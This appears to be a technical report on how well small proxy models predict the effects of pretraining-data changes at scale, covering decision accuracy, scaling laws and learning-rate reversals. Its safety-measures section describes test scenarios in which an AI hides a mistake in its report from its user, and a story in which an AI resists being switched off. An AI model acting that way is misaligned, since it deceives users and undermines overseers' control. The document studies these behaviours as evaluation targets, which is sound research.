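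The choice of held-out text can also change which training corpus looks better. On text from the Pile, the transformer trained on the Pile has a loss of 2.75 and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a loss of 3.89. On text from FineWeb-Edu, the Pile-trained one has the higher loss, 3.32 compared with 2.90. A model trained on a filtered corpus will have the same advantage on held-out text that passed through the same filter.

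Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity–capability correspondence". They rely on it to compare architectures, but warn that changing the data breaks it, and conclude that small experiments currently have limited power to predict the outcome of data changes at scale. Their argument is a good one against judging data by general loss, but the conclusion seems too pessimistic, because developers can measure loss on benchmark answers instead, and the decision accuracies above are well over 50%.

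*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites a correlation of about −0.95 between bits per character and benchmark scores across 31 language models. This appears to be evidence to the contrary, since the models presumably were not all trained on the same data. But a correlation can be this high across models of widely different ability without helping to choose between two models of the same size and similar loss, which is the comparison a data experiment usually requires.

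### Safety measures for a small base model

Few standard safety tests suit a base model of GPT-2's size, because most are designed for assistants that follow instructions. Four kinds of measure require only that the model assign probabilities to text or write fluent continuations.

**Loss on a forbidden subject** is the most direct measure of a filter that removes knowledge. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles, biology articles, and papers about unrelated subjects. The biology articles are an important control. In an invented example, a rise in loss of 0.30 nats on medicine and 0.02 on biology would mean the filter was precise, while rises of 0.30 and 0.25 would mean it had also removed much of biology.

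A high loss can overstate how much knowledge is missing. In one of Rathi and Radford's methods, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training algorithm ignores its predictions of them. They point out that this acts directly on the loss, so they also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions. Their smaller models were too weak for this test.

Filtering can also make a subject's vocabulary less probable, which raises the loss even if the right answer remains just as probable relative to the wrong ones. Suppose an unfiltered model gives the right drug name a probability of 0.04 and three wrong ones 0.02 each, while the filtered model gives them 0.004 and 0.002. The right name is ten times less probable in the filtered model, but its share of the four names' combined probability is 40% in both. This share, which Magnusson and colleagues call the normalised correct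 probability, is therefore worth reporting alongside the loss.

**Toxicity of continuations** measures how often a model produces abusive text. The test gives the model several hundred sentence openings, samples multiple continuations for each, and runs a classifier on them. The result depends on the classifier, which may flag a harmless mention of a minority group and miss polite contempt. Dull or repetitive text will also look safe, so the developer should check that the continuations are equally fluent in both arms.

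How toxicity is counted also matters. One measure is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation out of 25. If each continuation has a 2% chance of being toxic, that share is 40%, and halving the chance to 1% cuts it to 22%. But halving the chance from 20% to 10% only cuts the share from 99.6% to 93%, which makes a large improvement look small. Measuring the share of all continuations that are toxic avoids this problem.

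**Paired sentences** measure social bias. The two sentences differ in one detail, for example "The nurse said that she was late" and "The nurse said that he was late", and the software compares their probabilities. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped version is more probable. This requires no sampling or classifier, so it works on very small models. Differences in how common words are can skew the score. The developer can correct for this by measuring how far "nurse" shifts the balance between "she" and "he" compared with a neutral word such as "person". Opposite biases can also cancel out, so a score of 50% doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. Van der Wal also found that gender-bias scores vary widely between seeds, so they need cautious reading. Even a reliable score would not show whether an assistant built on the model treats job applicants unfairly.

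**A forced choice between two actions** is the nearest equivalent to a test of behaviour. The prompt describes a situation, such as an AI system finding a mistake in its own report, and the software compares the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the system tells its user and one in which it hides the mistake. The difference between the two log-probabilities, adjusted for length, gives a continuous score. The main risk is that one continuation is more probable because its wording is more common. Using several paraphrases of each action reduces that risk. So does adding a version of the scene about a human accountant, since an intervention meant to change expectations about AI should change the score more in the AI version than in the human one.

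A small model may also respond to single words without following the situation. The developer can check for this by asking factual questions about the same scenes, such as who made the mistake. If the model answers these no better than chance, its choices between actions mean very little.

These tests cannot measure many behaviours. A base model has no policy of refusing harmful requests, so measuring refusals requires post-training, as does measuring whether a model flatters the user or keeps to instructions over a long conversation. Deceiving an evaluator over many steps, finding a security flaw in real software, and giving expert help with a weapon also require a larger model, because they depend on abilities that a GPT-2-sized model lacks. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show them.

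### Does a forced choice show what a model would do?

A sceptic could say that a base model's choice shows only what it predicts a character will do. If a story's AI system learns that engineers plan to switch it off, a model trained on a lot of science fiction may well predict that the AI resists, because such stories often go that way. This is a reasonable prediction about fiction, and a more capable model might make it with more confidence, but it doesn't show that the model itself would resist anything.

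This correctly describes what the test measures. A base model has no fixed role in the text and will continue a villain's speech as readily as a judge's. A developer can see this by adding "ruthless" or "loyal" to the description of the AI. If the model's choice changes with the adjective, the result depends heavily on the character in the prompt, and a single percentage for "how often the model behaves well" would be misleading.

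The result is still relevant. If software connects a base model to a tool and carries out whatever action the model predicts next, the predicted action is the action taken. More importantly, post-training starts from the base model. An assistant's behaviour plausibly depends partly on how the base model predicts AI assistants will behave, so data that change those predictions would change the starting point. Post-training might preserve the difference or remove it, and no test on the base model can show which.

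The developer can write the same dilemma as a third-person story and as a conversation in which the assistant speaks next. If the added documents were stories and the model's choice changes only in the story version, the model has probably learned how that kind of story goes. If the choice also changes in the conversation version, that is better evidence that the documents would affect an assistant's behavior, because post-training uses that format. The direct test is to post-train both arms identically and compare the two assistants, which takes little compute at GPT-2's size. The developer still needs to ask the factual questions about each scene, since a small assistant may choose the good action without having understood the situation.

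## How well do small models pick the best data for general capability?

DataDecide, a suite of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in April 2025, provides the fullest public evidence on this question. They trained small and larger models on the same data recipes, so they could count how often the recipe that did better in small models also did better in larger ones.

### The DataDecide experiment

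The suite covers 25 recipes. Some are well-known public corpora, such as C4, Dolma 1.7 and FineWeb-Edu. Others are altered versions, such as Dolma without its code, Dolma without Reddit, or web text filtered to the 10% of documents that a quality classifier scored highest. Magnusson's team trained every recipe at 14 sizes, from 3.7 million to 1.18 billion parameters (not counting embeddings), with three seeds each.

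The suite uses 100 training tokens per parameter, five times the ratio that the 2022 "Chinchilla" study found close to optimal for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often exceed the Chinchilla ratio because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run.

The target was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at the largest size, averaged over the three seeds.

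The 25 recipes form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. Ranking the recipes by their scores at 150 million parameters picked the right winner in about 80% of the pairs, a share called the decision accuracy. That is about 240 pairs right and 60 wrong. Random guessing would get about 150 right. Heineman and colleagues note that decision accuracy is a rescaled version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. Here tau is about (240 − 60) / 300, or 0.6.

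By the 6ND formula, a run at 150 million parameters uses about 2% of the compute of a run at the target size, so ranking all 25 recipes takes about half as much compute as training one target model. The 80% figure applies to a developer who does one run per recipe, because Magnusson's team ranked the recipes three times, using one seed each time, and averaged the results.

Decision accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. It made little difference whether the compute was used to train a small model to the end or a larger one partway.

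### Are the wrong calls near ties?

Sixty wrong choices between recipes matter much less if the recipes are about equally good. Magnusson and colleagues do not list which pairs the small models got wrong, but their other results suggest that many are near ties.

For the noisiest recipes at the target size, the gap between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as calculated earlier. When two of these recipes differ by less than that, it is unclear which is better even at the large size. Some recipes also share most of their text, such as Dolma without Reddit and Dolma without Flan (a collection of instruction examples). Decision accuracy was higher on benchmarks with little noise or a wide spread of scores between recipes, as expected if small gaps cause most of the errors.

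Some of the wrong predictions may reflect real crossovers, where the better recipe changes with model size. Magnusson and colleagues reason that there can't be many, or ranking recipes at a single size would not predict the better one so well. But they also saw the recipes' trends cross frequently, and say it is difficult to tell a true crossover from noise.

A simple statistical model gives a sense of proportion. Suppose the recipes' scores at the two sizes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Then

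$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

and 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. The chance of a right call depends on how far apart the two recipes are:

| Gap between the two recipes, in standard deviations of all the recipes' scores | Chance that the small models pick the right one |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% |

Under this statistical model, about 51 of the 60 errors would fall on pairs of recipes less than one standard deviation apart, and probably none on pairs more than two apart. The top recipe at 150 million parameters would be, on average, 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean at the target size, compared with about 2.0 for the true best of the 25. A developer who chose it would therefore get about four-fifths of the possible gain. However, the model assumes a normal distribution, and a recipe whose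 advantage fades with size would violate that assumption.

The table also suggests that 80% is too optimistic for many data interventions, because they change the text much less than switching between these recipes does. For those interventions, the chance that a single pair of small runs gives the right direction is closer to 60%. Extra seeds would improve that chance, but only by reducing errors that come from noise, not those that come from crossovers.

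### Differences between benchmarks

The compute needed to predict the better dataset varied widely across the ten benchmarks. ARC-Easy needed about 100,000 times less compute than a target run, roughly the amount used to train the smallest model in the suite. MMLU and ARC-Challenge also took little compute to predict. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to), decision accuracy began to rise only after compute passed a certain threshold. On BoolQ, the only models that predicted better than chance were partly trained copies of the target models.

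Switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer removed much of this disadvantage, helping the smaller models on five of the ten benchmarks. With 0.01% of the target's compute, about what a 10-million-parameter model uses, decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests MBPP and HumanEval. But as the proxy's compute came within a factor of ten of the target's, ordinary accuracy tended to be the better predictor, while the probability measure stayed flat or got worse.

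Oddly, the summed probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted which data would do better about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the sum may reflect whether the model has seen much text on the subject.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* makes this explanation more plausible. It measures how well a corpus matches a benchmark using nothing but word counts. If Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus, the mismatch is

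$$\text{UCE} = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log P(w)$$

Among models of 3.36 billion parameters trained on C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, the model trained on the corpus with the lowest mismatch for a benchmark had the highest accuracy on it, for all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. The best corpus was FineWeb-Edu for the four science tests, DCLM for SocialIQA and SWAG (another test of everyday situations), and C4 for HellaSwag and PIQA. The 420-million-parameter models compared earlier showed a similar pattern.

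This may partly explain why tiny models can pick the best data at all. A score partly reflects how closely the training vocabulary matches the benchmark's, and that match is the same whatever the size of the model. But the winning corpus may therefore suit the benchmarks without making the model more capable in general. When the same researchers filtered DCLM to match the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, accuracy on those seven rose each time they tightened the filter, but the average on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Developers who choose data by benchmark scores should therefore also check the winning corpus on a few benchmarks they didn't use to choose it.

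Two newer methods make very small models better at picking data by scoring them on worked solutions. One, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, measures the small model's loss on a solution written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident of. On the DataDecide recipes, proxies of under 100 million parameters reached 80.8% decision accuracy with this method, and matched the older measures with at least 100 times less compute. This result covers only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder tests such as MATH500 were too noisy at this scale.

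*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* claims a roughly 10,000-fold saving over ordinary benchmark scores, again on the DataDecide recipes. It draws on a library of 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses. With so many measures, one can look good by luck. In a separate test on finished reasoning models, the best single measure had a rank correlation of 0.62 with true performance when the researchers chose it using all the results, but only 0.54 when they chose it using other tasks and a subset of the models.

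### Do scaling laws do better than a ranking at one size?

Ranking data recipes at one model size assumes that their order will be the same at the target size. Scaling laws avoid this assumption because the developer trains models of several sizes on each recipe, fits a curve to each recipe's results, and compares the curves at the target size.

Magnusson and colleagues used a two-step method. The first step predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the training compute C:

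$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how far above it the model starts and how quickly the gap closes. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Accuracy stays near the floor b while the loss is high, rises by a total of a as the loss falls past L₀, and then levels off. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative here because accuracy rises as loss falls. The team fitted the first curve only to finished runs, because the learning-rate schedule affects the loss partway through training. They fitted the second curve to all checkpoints.

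Two invented recipes, X and Y, show what the method could add. Recipe X has a loss of 0.60 + 0.60/C^0.3 and recipe Y has a loss of 0.63 + 0.50/C^0.3, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.130 | Y |
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.881 | Y |
| 100 | 0.751 | 0.756 | X |
| 1,000 | 0.676 | 0.693 | X |

A developer who ranked the recipes at 1 or 10 would wrongly choose Y for a target of 1,000. Curves fitted to exact losses at 1, 3.2 and 10 would predict that X overtakes Y. But real losses are noisy, and extrapolation magnifies the noise. If the measured loss of X at 10 were too high by 0.01, the fitted curve would predict a loss of 0.736 at 1,000 instead of 0.676. That error is more than three times the gap between the recipes, so the developer would still choose Y.

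Magnusson's team tried eight versions of the method, which differed in the number of fitted constants, whether they dropped early checkpoints, and whether they predicted accuracy directly from compute. For the same compute, none gave better decisions than ranking the datasets at one model size. When the fit included every size below the target, the standard version missed the target models' accuracy by 3.1 points on average, the best version by 2.6, and the worst by 65. The worst version was meant to separate the effect of parameters from the effect of tokens, which is probably impossible when every model has about the same number of tokens per parameter.

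An average prediction error of 3 points can be too large to rank two recipes correctly, because their scores can easily differ by less than that. But a method that overestimates every recipe by 3 points would still rank them perfectly. A developer therefore can't judge from prediction error alone whether a scaling law will lead to the right choice of data.

The result applies to eight fairly simple methods and to target models of about 1 billion parameters. In a summary published by their institute, Ai2, Magnusson's team say that scaling laws should in principle be better at catching crossovers, and they offer the suite for testing new scaling laws. For now, developers have no good evidence that spreading a fixed budget over several model sizes leads to better choices.

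### Do data changes move small and large models together?

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changing the training corpus shifts the loss of small and large models in the same way. They trained a 760-million-parameter reference model and a range of smaller proxies from scratch on each of ten corpora. Six came from natural sources, such as Wikipedia, books and research papers. Algorithms selected the other four, and one of these algorithms picked the documents expected to do the most harm. For each of six test sets, the team compared each proxy's ten losses with the reference model's ten.

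The losses of 57-million-parameter proxies generally correlated highly with those of the reference model, although the proxies used 175 times less compute. (In the paper's appendix, the small model in this comparison has 82 million parameters and uses 85 times less compute, so the exact ratio is unclear.) The smallest proxies had 37 million parameters and used about 370 times less compute, but their losses still tracked the reference model's closely on four of the six test sets. The exceptions were SQuAD, a reading test, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

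Small proxy models could be useful even when their accuracy was no better than chance. On HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, the losses of such models still tracked those of the reference model. This fits the DataDecide finding that probabilities can reveal differences between data recipes before accuracy does.

The ten corpora are so different that these correlations don't show whether a proxy can separate two versions of the same web corpus, as most filtering experiments require. For example, at any size, a model trained on code documentation will be worse at reading comprehension than one trained on Wikipedia.

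In another experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies of 125 million parameters and up to estimate which individual documents would help on SQuAD or LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word), then trained the reference model on those documents. Documents chosen by any of the proxies beat a random selection, but the benefit started to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's. Choosing individual documents seems to need a proxy much closer in scale to the reference model than comparing whole corpora does.

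### Targets above 1 billion parameters

Neither DataDecide nor Khaddaj's team went beyond about 1.2 billion parameters. The best test on a larger target comes from an older paper, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024). It set up a competition in which researchers curate web text and train models on it with fixed code at a choice of scales. Such a competition would be of little use if the best method at a small scale lost at a large one, so the paper compared ten curation methods at several sizes. One run at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, takes 3,700 hours on an H100.

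| Proxy size | H100 hours per run | Correlation with results at 6.9B | Equivalent decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 26 | 0.838 | 82% |
| 1.4 billion | 240 | 0.956 | 91% |
| 2.8 billion | 740 | 0.982 | 94% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it uses the formula above, which assumes normally distributed scores. Li and colleagues describe the correlations as rank correlations, but they report Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With only ten methods, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation is wide, running from about 0.44 to 0.96, which corresponds to a decision accuracy between 65% and 91%.

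Work from 2025 and 2026 has added relatively little evidence at this scale. *Olmix* (2026) tested proxies for choosing the proportions of different data sources, but its targets had 1 billion parameters. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation with the targets of about 0.89 or more, compared with only 0.73 for those with 1 million. The paper measured performance in bits per byte, which is easier to predict than accuracy.

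*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* includes target models of 13 and 32 billion parameters, but those tests used the same corpus throughout and varied only the amount of training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. They show that a 1-billion-parameter model can help predict the benefit of training for longer, not which corpus is better. The paper did compare two corpora at 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence because a random guess would rank a single pair correctly half the time.

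*HoneyBee* (2025) found that the average accuracies of models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were strongly correlated across different training sets. This is encouraging, but the models reason about images, and the smaller one was more than a third the size of the larger.

In public tests of text pre-training that compare more than a few recipes, the largest target models have about 7 billion parameters, and the smallest proxy tested against a target of that size had about 400 million. Nobody appears to have published a direct test from GPT-2 small to 7 billion. Combining the DataDecide result (150 million to 1 billion) with the DataComp-LM result (1.4 to 6.9 billion), and assuming that the errors of the two steps are unrelated, gives a decision accuracy of about 78%. This is a guess, but it suggests that accuracy need not be much worse over the longer jump.

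The gap to the largest models is much wider. At $3 an hour, one of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs in this comparison costs about $11,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a leading system. Companies that build leading systems have probably compared small and large models across much more of this range, but they rarely publish the results.

The two main tests also used the same learning rate for every recipe at a given size. Wang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate can change which recipe performs best.

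## Can a change of training settings reverse the result?

A change of training settings can reverse the result. The setting most likely to do so is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. If the rate is too low, the model learns little before its training data runs out, and if it is too high, the steps overshoot and training can break down. Most data experiments use the same learning rate for every dataset they compare, but the best rate depends partly on the data, so a shared rate can favor one dataset over another.

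Wang and colleagues argue that the usual comparison therefore answers the wrong question. In a company, one team picks the corpus and another then tunes the training settings for that corpus before the large run. What the first team needs to find is

$$D^{*}=\arg\min_{D}\;\min_{\lambda}\;L(D,\lambda)$$

where L is the large model's loss on test text, D is the corpus and λ stands for the training settings. In words, it is the corpus that gives the best large model when each corpus has its own best settings.

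### Two reversals

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on DCLM and on a more strictly "deduplicated" version, meaning one that removes more documents with internal repetition. DCLM drops a document if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10% of its characters, and the stricter version drops it at 3%. The researchers used two similar learning rates, both typical of what practitioners choose, with three seeds each.

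At the lower learning rate, training on the original DCLM gave a lower loss on text from the Pile and a higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the more strictly filtered version did better on both. The team suggests that loosely filtered text favours smaller learning rates, which is plausible, but one pair of corpora isn't enough to establish it.

Their second example compares six mixtures from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus whose documents are sorted by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. At a learning rate of 0.003, the best mixture seemed to be 70% text more like Wikipedia and 30% text less like it. When each mixture was trained at its own best rate, an even split beat that mixture by more than 0.05 in loss. Training at rates below 0.001 ranked the mixtures in the right order. These models had 1 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to very small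 models. However, 0.003 is three times the highest rate the team tried when tuning its target models, and a careful developer might never have used it.

### Why the order can flip

The mechanism is easiest to see in a single training step. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g be the gradient on a batch of training text, g_val the gradient on the test text, and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηg, and the test loss then changes by approximately

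$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term measures how closely the two gradients align. If the step that helps on the training text also helps on the test text, the product is large and the test loss falls. The second term corrects for curvature, which the matrix H describes. The gradient gives the slope only at the start of the step, and on a surface that curves upwards, a long step reduces the loss by less than that slope predicts. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter.

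In an invented example, corpus A has an agreement of 0.5 and a curvature of 8, and corpus B has an agreement of 0.4 and a curvature of 2.

| Learning rate | Fall in test loss with A | Fall in test loss with B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.0039 | A |
| 0.033 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 0.0150 | 0.0175 | B |
| Each corpus's own best (0.0625 for A, 0.2 for B) | 0.0156 | 0.0400 | B |

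At a low learning rate, corpus A does better because its gradient points in a more useful direction. At a higher rate, its larger curvature penalty outweighs that advantage. Random variation between batches adds to the penalty, so noisier gradients do more harm at high rates, especially with small batches.

The last row shows that a team planning to tune the learning rate for whichever corpus it picks should pick B, even though a very low rate favours A. At a very low rate, the formula ranks corpora by their agreement alone, but with tuning it ranks them by the agreement squared divided by the curvature. The expansion explains why the order can change with the learning rate, but it would take separate evidence to show that the order at a low rate is the right one.

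### A very small learning rate for the proxy

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the proxy at a very small learning rate, about 0.00001 to 0.000001. This is 30 to 300 times smaller than the usual rate for GPT-2 small, 0.0003.

They tested it on 23 data recipes: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three public web corpora, six RedPajama-V2 mixtures and four stricter versions of DCLM. The proxies were GPT-2 small and two other models, with 70 million and 125 million parameters. The main targets were GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B. For each recipe, the team tuned the target separately over 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, most of which a normal small-scale test would not need.

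| Proxy's learning rate | Target | Rank correlation with the tuned target | Equivalent decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.0003 or 0.001) | GPT-2 Large | Below 0.75 | Below about 78% |
| Under 0.0001 | GPT-2 Large | Above 0.92 | Above about 88% |
| 0.00001 (GPT-2 small only) | Pythia-1B | Above 0.95 | Above about 90% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes normally distributed scores, as before. If a team ran the small test at the standard rates, then trained and tuned full-sized models on its top few recipes, the best of those models could still have a loss more than 0.25 above that of the true best recipe.

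The small learning rate also makes results vary less between seeds, because chance has less effect when the steps are smaller. It also lets the ranking settle early. Proxies with 70 million parameters reached a correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of their 11,000 steps. Changing the proxy's batch size or weight decay made little difference, and correlations stayed above 0.90.

The team also tested its explanation directly by adding up the agreement between training and test gradients over the first 2,000 steps. At small learning rates, the recipes ranked almost identically by this total in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large (correlation above 0.98). At higher learning rates, the totals from GPT-2 small predicted the tuned target's ranking fairly well (about 0.88), even where the proxy's own loss predicted it poorly (below 0.4). So gradient agreement seems to be a stable property of the data, at least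 for these recipes.

My main doubt concerns the test text.

The main correlations use loss on the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes are mixtures of Pile sources. A model trained on text like the Pile has an advantage on that test at any size, and the advantage can appear even when the model is barely trained. Loss on general text can also miss large differences in ability, as the earlier comparison of C4 and FineWeb-Edu showed. But the small learning rate improved the rankings on nearly all the separate measures, including benchmarks, which is better evidence that the method finds useful data.

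### How this compares with DataDecide's 80%

DataDecide's 80% decision accuracy measures how often results from small models identify the winning recipe under preset training settings. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on the model's size and its number of training tokens, not on the recipe, even for the target models. In the experiments by Wang's team, the winner is the recipe that does best after tuning, so the 80% figure does not measure how often small models' results would identify it.

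Preset settings could make small models look more reliable than they are. If the rule happens to choose learning rates that suit loosely filtered text at every size, that text will win in both the small and the large models, but tuning the large model would remove the reason they agree. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about DataDecide, but they did not retune its target models, so nobody knows how many of its winners would change. Their method improved on the standard learning rate, but this does not show that it would improve on DataDecide's 80%, because the recipes, the models and the main test all differ.

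The DataDecide figure is the more relevant one for a developer who will use the same training settings for every corpus. Most developers of large models tune their settings to the corpus, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic for them.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that a small learning rate can preserve the right order, but only for random-feature models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer has random weights that never change, so only the second layer learns. The theorem assumes that:

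- the training labels contain no noise, and the training data cover the whole range of possible inputs;
- an infinitely wide version of the network could learn each corpus's underlying pattern exactly;
- with enough width and training, the settings that do best on the test data also fit the training pattern exactly;
- the two corpora differ in the best test loss they can achieve.

If the network is wide enough and trains for enough steps, the theorem then guarantees the right order, on average over training runs, for learning rates in the range

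$$\frac{c_0}{T}\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;\min(\alpha B m,\ \eta_{\max})$$

where T is the number of steps, B the batch size, m the width of the network, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the data. The upper limit keeps the steps small. The lower limit is easy to overlook. It requires the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps to be large enough for the network to get close to its final answer.

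The language-model proxies probably don't meet that condition. GPT-2 small trained for about 19,000 steps. On most steps, its optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, even a weight pushed in the same direction throughout training would move by only about 0.016, which is less than the typical standard deviation of GPT-2's starting weights, 0.02. At the standard rate of 0.0003, it could move by nearly 5. The paper describes rates as small as 0.000001 as impractical for complete training because the model converges too slowly.

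The theorem applies to a network that has nearly finished learning, so it doesn't cover the barely trained models that the experiments use to rank corpora. The case for the remedy therefore rests on the experiments, which use target models of at most 1 billion parameters and never repeat any text.

### Does the remedy suit safety measures?

It probably doesn't for most of them, although Wang's team did not test any. A model that has learned very little may not show the behaviour at all, and the developer would then have caused a floor effect.

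Toxicity is the clearest case because the test needs fluent continuations, and a model close to its starting weights produces strings of common words. A classifier might rate the output from both arms as harmless, whatever their training text contained. In a forced choice between telling a user about a mistake and hiding it, the model's answer would mostly depend on how common the words in each option are. Loss on a forbidden subject should still move in the right direction, since measuring it requires no fluent output, but the gap between the arms would be a poor measure of how much knowledge the filter removes from a properly trained model.

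Using the small learning rate to test added documents has a more serious problem. By Wang's explanation, it ranks corpora mainly by how closely the training text resembles the test text. A developer who adds stories about honest AI systems already knows that they make the corpus more like a test made of such stories. The developer still needs to learn whether the model will behave differently in situations the stories don't describe, and testing a barely trained model can't show this.

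Runs at a very small learning rate can help check whether a filter makes the corpus worse for general capability, but runs at a normal, tuned rate are better for measuring the safety effect.

### How much tuning does a small model need?

Good training settings can be harder to find for a small model than for a larger one. Lourie and colleagues trained models of about 4 million to 268 million parameters with random combinations of seven settings, including learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million, the size of GPT-2 small.

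At those rates, a developer who tries four random combinations has about a 28% chance of finding one that good at 4 million parameters, and about a 73% chance at 134 million. They would need 37 tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger to be 95% sure of finding one. Experienced developers make better guesses than random picks from these wide ranges, so they should need fewer tries. But 0.1 bits per character is a generous margin, roughly 0.3 nats per token in ordinary English, which is far more than the effect of most data interventions.

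Poor tuning can hide regularities that exist. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on larger ones:

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Part of the reason is that fewer settings matter as models grow. The team estimates an "effective number" of settings, γ, which falls towards one in the larger models. With M random tries, the loss still to be gained from better tuning shrinks roughly as

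$$\varepsilon \sim M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Quadrupling the number of tries cuts that remaining loss by a factor of about 2.5 if γ is 3, and by a factor of 16 if γ is 1.

Small runs are at least cheap to repeat. One run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million. At the earlier estimate of $5 per run, 256 runs of GPT-2 small would cost about $1,300 for one corpus, or $32,000 for 25 corpora.

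Lourie and colleagues used a single corpus, FineWeb-Edu, and limited their method to changes in the model, so their results do not show that wide tuning would make small models rank corpora correctly. But any data experiment has to choose settings for its small models, so their finding about sensitivity is still relevant. It suggests that a preset learning rate is riskier for a small model than for the larger target model, for which more of the possible settings are close to the best.

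### Choosing a rate for two similar corpora

Many interventions change only about 1% of the text, and these usually don't need a full learning-rate search in every arm. The loss is almost flat near the best learning rate. In the one-step formula, a rate 5% above the best loses only 0.25% of the possible improvement, while a rate 50% above it loses 25%. If a small intervention barely shifts the best rate, tuning only the untreated arm and using its rate in both arms should give nearly the same comparison as tuning each arm separately.

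The model trained on unchanged data needs a properly tuned learning rate, because the effect of even a small data change can reverse at a badly chosen rate. Changing less of the text shrinks the differences in gradient agreement and curvature by roughly the same proportion, so the learning rate at which they balance may not change much.

It is also wise to stay away from the highest rate that works. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* gives a good example.

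For a model with 130 million parameters, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports a loss of 3.535 at a learning rate of 0.008 and 3.539 at 0.016, a difference small enough to be noise from the random seed. At 0.032 the loss was 7.802, so training had failed. If two runs are compared at the same learning rate, close to the point where training fails, their losses could differ greatly because only one of them failed.

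A direct check is to repeat the comparison at half and double the chosen learning rate. Two arms, three rates and three seeds make 18 runs, which cost about $90 in total for GPT-2 small.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes a test of whether a safety-related effect holds when the settings change. Its models learned an artificial language under one of two training curricula, called balanced and imbalanced, and were then fine-tuned. The researchers measured how often the models still gave "misaligned" completions to prompts designed to elicit them. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001, and separately the number of layers and the batch size, with ten seeds for each configuration. Across the range of settings, models trained on the imbalanced curriculum kept more of the misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, so the direction of the effect did not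 depend on one particular setting. The task is far simpler than natural language, though, and the researchers changed only one setting at a time.

If the direction of the effect changes between nearby learning rates, adding seeds at one of them will only make the estimate for that rate more precise.

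## How should the amount of removed or added data change with scale?

Even a well-tuned small test can mislead a developer about how much text to remove or add. If a strict filter works best for GPT-2 small on a short run, a larger model on a longer run may still do better with a looser one. The best proportions for a mixture, or the best amount of added text, may also change with scale.

### Does strict filtering still help large models?

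Quality filters discard most of the web. DCLM-Baseline, for example, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or about 3.8 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. Its developer therefore has to repeat the filtered text or loosen the filter.

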